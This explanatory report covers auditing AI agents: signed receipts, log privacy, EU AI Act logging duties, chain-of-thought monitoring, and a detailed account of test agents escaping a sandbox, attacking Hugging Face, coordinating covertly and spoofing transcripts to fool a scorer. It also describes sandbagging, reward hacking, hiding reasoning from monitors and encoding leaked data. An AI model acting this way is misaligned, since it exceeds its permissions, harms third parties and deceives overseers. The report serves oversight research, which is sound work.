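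Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request, because it contains only hashes of the request and response. Figuera did not measure how long it takes to send a receipt to a public log, but the service could send it after replying to the agent.

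A much larger obstacle is that the scheme works only if services choose to issue receipts, and they have little reason to. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. If the agent acts through a service that doesn't take part, or changes files on its own machine, no receipt exists, and the owner can't tell from the receipts whether it acted. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can also sign a false receipt.

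Receipts don't guarantee completeness even when every service takes part. If the public log holds 20 receipts and its operator returns only 10, all 10 will pass every check. To guard against this, the owner can download the whole log, or services can publish each receipt in several independent logs.

The shop would learn little about its own refunds from receipts, since the payments ledger already lists them. Receipts would be more useful if another company ran the agent and the shop couldn't see the services the agent called. They would also help in a dispute with the payment service, because the service could not withdraw a receipt it had signed and published, even if it later changed its ledger.

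### Privacy and retention

A record that nobody can change conflicts with a customer's request to delete her data. If her address is in entry 500 of a hash chain, deleting it breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store each entry's contents separately and put only their hash in the chain, so that the shop can delete the address and keep the chain intact. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recommends that checkpoints and other evidence held outside the organisation also contain only hashes.

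A hash does not hide a short, guessable value such as an order number, because anyone can hash every possible order number and look for a match. Such values need a random number mixed in before hashing. The harness must also write each entry in one fixed form before hashing it, because the same amount written as "34" and as "34.00" produces different hashes, and the mismatch would look like tampering.

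*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry with a separate key. An auditor who is investigating three refunds out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those entries. Deleting an entry is harder because the system derives each key from a key for the whole batch, so a destroyed key can be derived again while the batch key exists. The shop has to destroy or replace the batch key, after preserving access to any other entries it wants to keep. The designers don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law. Compliance would depend on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data could still identify someone.

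NovaFabric removes secrets that end up in a log by accident and adds a signed statement that it has done so, which lets the operator share the log without revealing them. With a corrected set of rules, it removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes in place.

Publishing encrypted receipts reveals less than publishing logs, but a stranger reading Sello's public log could still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belonged to the same token. The stranger could use this to estimate how many refunds the shop makes, but could not tell who receives them.

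Zhao and colleagues suggest that a second record should contain only the fields needed for the verdict. For the shop's claim, these are the order, the amount, the time, the grant and the program that made the request. Deleting even these fields too early leaves only a hash, which proves that an entry existed but not what it contained.

### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific legal requirements on logging and human oversight, which apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

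| Article | Requirement for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system and interrupt it, understand its limitations, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Organisations that use the system must keep the logs for at least six months |

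Under Article 12, such systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Zhang describes the six-month minimum in Article 19. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* gives the equivalent rule for organisations that use a system, but it is a company's unfinished compliance documentation, so readers who depend on the rule should check the Act itself.

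These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set fixed delays for the high-risk obligations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the article now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Older guides still give August 2026 for the Annex III uses. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A bank's agent that assesses loan applications would probably fall within these categories, but a refund agent probably would not.

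Article 12 requires that systems be able to record events, but it doesn't define good evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering, and Zhao and colleagues add that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A harness log that the agent could edit might therefore meet the wording without convincing anyone. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that ordinary event logs don't satisfy the article in high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a log of the shop's approvals could show that Maya clicked 200 times without showing that she had read anything.

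Technical standards are more detailed, but most of those written for agents are still drafts. The closest to an agreed text is *AI Identity Management System*, a September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards such as OAuth. Zhao and colleagues report that the draft requires tamper-evident audit records. It also states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", which matches Tuesday's verdict. But its minimum fields include the requested action and not the arguments that determine its effect, so a compliant record could show that the agent requested a refund but omit the amount. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks that the non-profit OWASP published in December 2025, does recommend recording those arguments. It is finished guidance, but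 following it is voluntary.

NIST has two relevant drafts open for comment, but neither fills the gap. AI 300-1, from July 2026, offers templates for documenting datasets and models and leaves whole systems, including their approval steps, to future work. AI 200-2, from August 2026, concerns evaluation. NIST's established risk management framework calls for documentation and audit trails, and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires event logging, but an individual IETF draft notes that neither specifies a format. Two standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were close to approval in September 2026.

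Other individual drafts, which the IETF has not adopted, propose the missing formats. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) builds on OAuth and token exchange so that an audit record could identify both the agent and the person it acts for. Another IETF draft, on evidence of agents' execution, sets the strictest condition of these texts. It calls for outsiders to be able to detect omissions in the records and to verify the records without the operator's cooperation. Zhao and colleagues' proof shows that an operator's own log can't meet that condition, however well the operator signs it.

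## What does reading the model's reasoning show that permissions and logs do not?

Even a complete payments ledger would not show the shop why its agent issued a refund, or what the agent noticed in a ticket and ignored. The reasoning trace might. Researchers usually call this text the model's *chain of thought*. For the customer whose mug arrived broken, it could read:

> She says the mug was broken. There's no photo, but $34 is under the limit. She also says a shard cut her son's hand. There's no field for that. I'll issue the refund and close the case.

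The harness log would contain only the lookups and the refund. The trace shows that the agent read the sentence about the injury and set it aside, so the shop would know to add a field for injuries.

### Who can read the trace

Customers of the large AI developers usually get only a summary of the model's reasoning, while the developer keeps the raw text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons for this. Competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

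A summary of a model's reasoning can omit the sentence a monitor needs, and sometimes there is no summary at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had planned to use such summaries for monitoring.

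Some outsiders can read raw traces. Developers shared them under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment. Apollo Research, another evaluator, could read Astra's traces on two of its three days of testing, but could not read those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

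A small business won't get access on these terms. It could run a model with openly available weights on its own machines and read all of its reasoning, or it could rely on the developer's monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for customers, including the raw traces.

Raw traces also create a privacy problem, because a model may repeat a customer's address or details of her son's injury while it reasons. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that a full record can expose sensitive data, while a compressed one can lack the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend giving each audience its own view, linked to the same action and source record.

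### How a second model scores a trace

People already skim the approval requests that agents send them, and they are unlikely to read thousands of traces more carefully. Developers therefore give the job to a second model, the *monitor*. At the shop, it could work like this:

1. The refund agent's model writes its reasoning and a tool call, here a $34 refund on order 1042.
2. A monitoring program sends the ticket, the trace and the tool call to the monitor, with a description of what counts as misbehaviour.
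3. The monitor returns a category, such as deception, and a severity score.
4. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. It then records the case, alerts a person or holds the refund.

The harness must wait for the monitor before running the tool call to be able to hold the refund, which adds delay. A monitor that runs afterwards can help explain a bad refund but can't prevent it. Either way, the shop pays for a second model to read what the first one wrote, and OpenAI describes the computing cost of its own monitoring as significant.

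OpenAI's monitor rates behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above. It also flagged 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400, at level 1 or 2. Investigating these minor flags as well would require far more staff than investigating only the serious ones.

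### What a trace can add

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues that monitors can search a model's reasoning for intent to misbehave. It also warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working if developers change how they build models.

Intent matters most when identical tool calls can have different reasons, as in the cases Vispute and Kadam describe. Suppose the refund agent's trace contains the sentence "The ticket tells support to refund order 1043 too, so I'll do that." A monitor reading the trace could hold the second refund before the payment service receives the request, even though the refund would pass a check on its amount.

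A trace can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects that were not part of the task. In a subset of runs that AISI considered more likely to produce such attacks, Astra discussed what was in scope in every trace, so it had not overlooked the question. In some runs it asked for permission, received only an automated message, recognised in its trace that the message was automated, and went ahead anyway. An action log would have recorded the attacks, but not that Astra had considered the scope or recognised the message as automated.

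The same traces show that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. This makes the result harder to interpret, because Astra might behave differently if it believed the targets were real. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

A trace may be the only direct evidence of a judgement that produces no unusual action. OpenAI gives the example of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does poorly on a test and its wrong answers look the same as honest failures. Similarly, if the refund agent closes a ticket without a refund, the log records that action, but the trace may show that the agent doubted the customer because of her spelling.

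A monitor can catch such things only if the trace is *monitorable*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires that whenever a model takes a harmful action that needs reasoning, its trace contす the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. The paper distinguishes monitorability from *faithfulness*, which is whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. A trace could be muddled about how the agent compared two orders and still show that it planned to refund a stranger.

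*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines how much a trace adds for an ideal monitor:

```
uplift = (accuracy with the prompt and the trace)
         − (accuracy with the prompt alone)
```

Suppose an ideal monitor that sees only the ticket could correctly judge 80% of the time whether a threat of a bad review had swayed the agent. If adding the trace raised this to 95%, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less because it can misread the trace. The shop also has its action logs, so it needs to know how much the trace adds to those.

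### Monitors with and without the trace

In March 2025, OpenAI published an early study of the method, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker and colleagues. Davies and Bearman cite it mainly for its warning that penalising what a model writes in its trace can teach the model to hide its intentions. The models available then are now several generations old.

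OpenAI's researchers next built a set of tests to compare monitors, and described the tests in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In each test, one model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what that model did. The right-hand column gives an example of each kind of question, using a refund as the task.

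| Type of test | What the monitor must work out | Refund version |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change the researchers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer | Did the threat of a bad review lead to the refund? |
| Process | Which steps the model took, on a task with few possible solutions | Did the agent compare the delivery date with the policy? |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has a property that researchers can measure separately | Did the agent close the ticket by a trick instead of solving the problem? |

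The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

```
g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags)
          × (share of other cases the monitor clears)
```

A monitor that flags everything catches every true case but clears none of the others, so it scores zero. One that catches 90% of true cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.855. The score doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is. If one ticket in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the second monitor will probably catch it but also raise about 50 false alarms.

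In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the monitor. Each monitor had the task, along with only the reasoning trace, only the actions and final answers, or all of these. Averaged over the tests, monitors with the reasoning trace did substantially better than those without it.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same ordering in a different kind of model. A looped model passes its data through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each word. Monitors that saw only the final answers did much worse than those that saw the reasoning trace. In several examples from one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, more loops led to shorter answers that no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced them, although the trace still did. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations,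 so the examples don't show how often this happens.

These results show that traces can help explain a model's reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that traces help prevent harm. Many of the test questions ask what influenced a model or which steps it followed, which is hard to tell from its actions. A shop that mainly fears forty improper refunds has less need of traces, because the refunds are themselves visible actions.

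OpenAI's tests similarly suggest that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions without the reasoning trace, while subtle misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake. When OpenAI instructed models to sabotage its code and hide it, monitors given actions did better than monitors given only the trace.

A model can score higher on action monitoring without behaving better. Astra scored higher than Sol partly because of a test in which both models leaked the same confidential financial figures. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous coded comments in a web page, while Sol used subtler methods such as image captions and the first letters of lines.

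According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to the model's reasoning. The comparisons use different tasks and measures, so the results can't be used to rank the companies' models.

### Influences that models leave out

A readable reasoning trace can still be misleading. Davies and Bearman identify three ways this happens, and no single test detects all of them.

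| Problem | What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer, then writes a plausible reason for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it |
| Scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter the trace, and check whether performance falls as expected |
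| Hidden encoding | The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether performance falls |

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect influences that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. The researchers nudged models towards particular answers, for example through a pattern in the position of the correct option, and counted only cases in which the model's behaviour had changed. The monitor, based on GPT-5, received the full trace and a description of the nudge to look for. It could be unreliable even under these favourable conditions. A shop would rarely have such a description, because it wouldn't know in advance whether its agent was responding to a threat, a customer's name or a hidden instruction.

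The researchers compared the monitor's verdicts with the judgments of people who reviewed 120 cases without seeing those verdicts. The monitor and the people agreed on 88.3% of the cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, so the failures are less likely to be the result of a poor monitor.

OpenAI found a similar problem with Astra on a set of health questions. A change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace appeared unrelated to the change. The refund agent might likewise approve more claims from polite customers, even though the reasoning in every trace is only about the order and the damage.

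Not everyone considers such results a serious objection. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from the belief that traces are often unfaithful. This is their impression of their own team's influence, but there is a good argument for the change. A model can respond to a nudge without mentioning it, but it may need written reasoning for a long and difficult plan. OpenAI's results support this, because when it asked Astra and Sol to solve hard maths problems secretly while writing software, neither could do so without the monitor noticing.

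The argument is less reassuring for the shop than for a company worried about elaborate sabotage. A model needs little reasoning to decide whether to believe a customer about a mug, so it can do so without writing down what swayed it. Traces are therefore least dependable for many of the small judgements that permissions and logs also miss.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning traces that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and some traces were empty or nearly empty. Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths. The gap narrowed for longer traces but remained in a few tests. In some coding tasks, Astra described a trick for passing the tests as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more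 likely to write that it was getting around a rule.

One cause may be that Astra needs less written reasoning. In AISI's tests without written reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A mode without reasoning would leave a monitor with only the actions, but OpenAI has no current plans to offer one.

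Astra can also control what it writes in its trace much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models problems along with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra in one case wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

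A model that can disguise its trace won't necessarily do so. Most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade the monitor. But in one test, a message that merely mentioned a monitor reading the trace led Astra to write much less, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks on a decoy server. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all the attacks.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because in its other tests the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release treats the model's own alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional layer, and calls for ways to audit models beyond reading the trace. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it hasn't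 said what the limit is.

The model's design may also matter. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped layers, and that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent it sets for models whose reasoning people can't read at all. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't account for Astra's greater control over its trace.

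Other developers report smaller changes. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but that its traces are still legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its trace slightly better than an earlier version could.

### How training can spoil the signal

If a developer finds bad intentions in traces and penalises them during training, the model can learn to stop writing about its intentions without changing what it does. This can happen because reinforcement learning, the method developers use to train models to reason, makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward, and leaving the intentions out of the trace avoids the penalty.

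Suppose the shop trains its agent with an automated grader that gives one point for every ticket the agent closes within a minute. An agent that checks each claim closes 70% of tickets in time, so it averages 0.7 points per ticket. An agent that skips the check closes them all in time and averages 1.0, whether or not it writes "skip the check" in its trace. The shop then deducts half a point whenever those words appear. Skipping the check openly now scores 0.5, less than the 0.7 for checking, but skipping it silently still scores 1.0. Training therefore favours skipping silently, and the shop loses the evidence that had revealed the problem.

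To avoid this, developers can hide the traces from the graders, so that only the actions and the final answer affect the reward. They can still run a monitor over the traces and use its findings to fix the task. The shop could reward correct refunds instead of fast ones, which removes the reason to skip the check. Some pressure on the traces may remain. If the shop trains ten agents and keeps the one its monitor flags least often, it may pick an agent whose traces reveal little about its behavior.

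Outsiders have to take a developer's word that it follows the practice. Davies and Bearman note that people outside a company often cannot verify whether training put pressure on the traces, and that companies consider details of their training commercially sensitive.

Hiding traces from graders may also not be enough. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra, yet the model's control over its trace grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but the increase correlated with Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning.

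A badly designed reward can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on rewards for something other than the intended task. The models exploited the flaw at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% on two other kinds of task, compared with an average of 5% for control models. With GPT-5.6 Luna reading the traces, the highest monitorability score was only 0.34. The monitor mostly failed by missing the exploitation, because it classified the traces as consistent with the intended task.

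A stronger monitor can't detect evidence that is missing from the trace, and using one helped little. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Luna raised the researchers' two scores by an average of 0.09 and 0.12.

### Six refund cases

The table compares the controls in six cases at the shop. In all six, the agent can read tickets and orders, issue refunds and email customers, and the payment service enforces the $50 limit. In the fifth case, the agent also has a command shell. The independent records come from the payment service, the mail server and the ticket system. The last column applies when a monitor reads the raw trace before the harness runs each tool call.

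| Case | Permissions | Harness log | Independent record | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a $340 refund | Refuse it, because the amount exceeds the limit | Shows the request and the refusal | Confirms that no money moved | May show whether the agent misread the price or ignored the limit |
| Injected text prompts a $45 refund | Allow it, because the amount is valid; a token for a different order would refuse it | Shows a normal refund; reveals the injected text only if it keeps the ticket's contents | Confirms the payment but not what prompted it | May show the agent following the text, in time to stop it; the agent may not mention the text |
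| The agent refuses deserving customers | Do nothing, because a refusal needs no permission | Shows tickets closed without refunds | Shows no payments, and any later complaints | May reveal a bad reason, or give a plausible one that hides it |
| The agent emails one customer's address to another | Allow it, because the agent may read orders and send email | Shows the recipient, and the address if it keeps the text | Proves that the email went out, and to whom | May show the agent's purpose before it sends the email |
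| A shell command issues a refund directly | Refuse it if the shell has no usable key or route to the payment service; otherwise allow it | Shows a command or script, perhaps not the refund | Shows the refund in the payments ledger | May show the plan, but not what a script does after it starts |
| The agent considers refunding a friend's order, then doesn't | Do nothing, because the agent requests no action | Shows nothing unusual | Shows nothing unusual | Contains the only evidence, which may be a false alarm |

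The case for reading a trace is weakest in the first row, because the payment service blocks the refund regardless of the agent's reasoning. In the fifth row, narrowing the shell's access prevents the refund, and if that restriction fails, the refund appears in the payments ledger. A trace would help the shop find out why the agent tried to issue the refund.

The shop could narrow the agent's permissions to guard against the injected refund and the leaked address, but this would also limit legitimate work. It could require the order number to match the ticket, which would stop a refund on a stranger's order but not an undeserved refund on the sender's own. It could also scan outgoing emails for addresses that don't belong to the recipient. The filter might miss an address that the agent had encoded, as Astra encoded the financial figures, but the reasoning trace might describe the encoding.

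Refused customers are harder to protect because nothing in the records looks like a violation. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a service agent can follow policy and still leave people without recourse. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, and only one clearly explained how someone could challenge an action. The shop shouldn't depend on the trace to catch unfair refusals, since an agent biased against some customers may never write down its bias. It could let customers appeal to a staff member and have Maya review a random sample of refusals.

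A reasoning trace can show that an agent considered an improper refund and rejected it. That agent did what the shop wants, so a monitor that stopped every such run would interrupt good work. But if the same plan recurs across many tickets, the shop can act before an agent issues an improper refund, for example by requiring staff to approve refunds on orders that don't match the ticket.

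## What did permissions, logs and reasoning traces contribute in real incidents?

The six refund cases are invented, but since July 2026 OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of real agents that went beyond what their operators allowed. In the best documented incident, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The useful questions about each incident are what access the agent had or gained, which check was missing or failed, which record revealed the action and how quickly, and what the reasoning trace added.

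### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

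The agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they used an internal service as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

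### Which permissions failed and which held

Each agent started with tools such as a command shell, and with a credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. Many workloads shared that credential. In late June, agents used it and a flaw in the service to make themselves administrators. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential from new workloads. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through it again.

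OpenAI also had network controls outside the sandbox. On 9 July, they blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly. The agent then got out through the package service, which the controls allowed it to use. The protection from such controls therefore depends on how secure the allowed services are.

A narrower credential would not have prevented the message board because, according to METR, agents could post on it with the minimum permissions needed to install packages. The service treated posting a message and fetching a package as the same kind of operation, much as the shop's payment service treats refunds for intact and broken mugs alike.

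At Hugging Face, the agents began with 14 user credentials they found exposed in a public dataset. All 14 still worked and allowed write access. The agents then obtained production credentials through flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and the scope of each credential determined what they could do with it. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a temporary credential for a single machine. It could read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent found a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's machines. That credential revealed about 54 destinations and gave the agent administrator-level read access to a cluster.

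Revoking credentials also worked. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents this way on 13 July, and their reasoning traces show them discovering that their credentials had stopped working. One agent attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

### Six warnings before anyone saw the whole attack

OpenAI had records of the agents' behaviour long before it understood what they were doing. The table lists the main ones from its report.

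| Date | Record | What it revealed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team's observation; the report doesn't say of which record | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security alert about scanning inside the research network | Test agents using the package service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
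| 5 July | An alert after the agents' activity had made the package service unavailable | An unauthorised administrator-level compromise | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | An intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related requests | Agents compromising OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
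| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | A probable link between the two intrusions | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven and a half days after they regained internet access on 8 July. It concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the agents had gone on to attack, and did not indicate any connection to Hugging Face.

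Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The clearest evidence is the alert of 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the right test and identified the message board, but the test continued. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or its significance. More detailed logs would have helped little, because the company already had the information but it had not reached someone who would act on it.

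The two companies connected their investigations by comparing records they had kept independently. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. Its own evidence also included the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. If an agent had falsified its transcript at OpenAI, those traces would still have been in Hugging Face's records.

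OpenAI's report does not say which of Hugging Face's records first exposed the intrusion there.

### How investigators rebuilt the agents' actions

Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs. They could establish what had happened on their own machines but had no access to the agents' reasoning. METR did. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked roughly as follows:

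1. They obtained a copy of the part of the package service that had served as the main message board. It held about 1.2 million entries in the agents' message format, most of them fragments of files, which came to more than 70,000 separate messages and files.
2. OpenAI searched its test transcripts for mentions of the board and supplied the matches. With an earlier selection, this gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.
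3. To find out whether agents were missing from the set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.
4. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action had happened. They tested the method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.
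5. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read and classify the transcripts, and checked some of the results by hand.

The fourth step would have been unnecessary if the harness had recorded the time of every action, as the shop's log entry does in its first field.

The last step is the weakest. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and its analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, most of which the investigators couldn't check. The investigators caught one agent overlooking a large amount of data and another inventing differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen access to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the first analysis agent didn't clearly call this deceptive. A second suggested the first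 might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but could not rule it out because the agents used the same model that had taken part in the attack. Even so, it says people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. An organisation that plans to read its agents' reasoning after an incident may therefore have to trust other agents to do most of the reading.

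### Why the agents attacked

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass their test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do. OpenAI likewise reported in August that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

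METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They believed that this scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they didn't submit it because they expected the scorer to fail them. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

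An investigator with only a list of network connections could not have found this false belief, but it appeared outside the agents' private reasoning too. They told each other on the message board that the scorer was strict. Messages are actions, so an ordinary log can record them if it keeps their contents. OpenAI used the same messages to show that agents had turned to the board mainly because of tasks no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

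METR had analysis agents classify the motives expressed in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
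| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose a primary motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check the classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. The percentages alone are therefore weak evidence for METR's explanation. Stronger evidence is that the agents could already calculate their flags, so they had little need to steal them.

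The traces were most useful for showing that the agents had recognised the limits of their task before they crossed them. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and gave its reason for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Traces from AISI's tests of Astra showed the same pattern.

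Traces also showed restraint, though rarely. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had the access to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but kept using its stolen credentials. METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered warning a person, and found between three and six. None of them warned anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it, although they hadn't looked for one.

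### When the transcript was wrong and the reasoning was right

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked hard to falsify them. Some interfered with the system that ran their tool calls, so that the transcript showed a false result or a command that had never run. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests. In one, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

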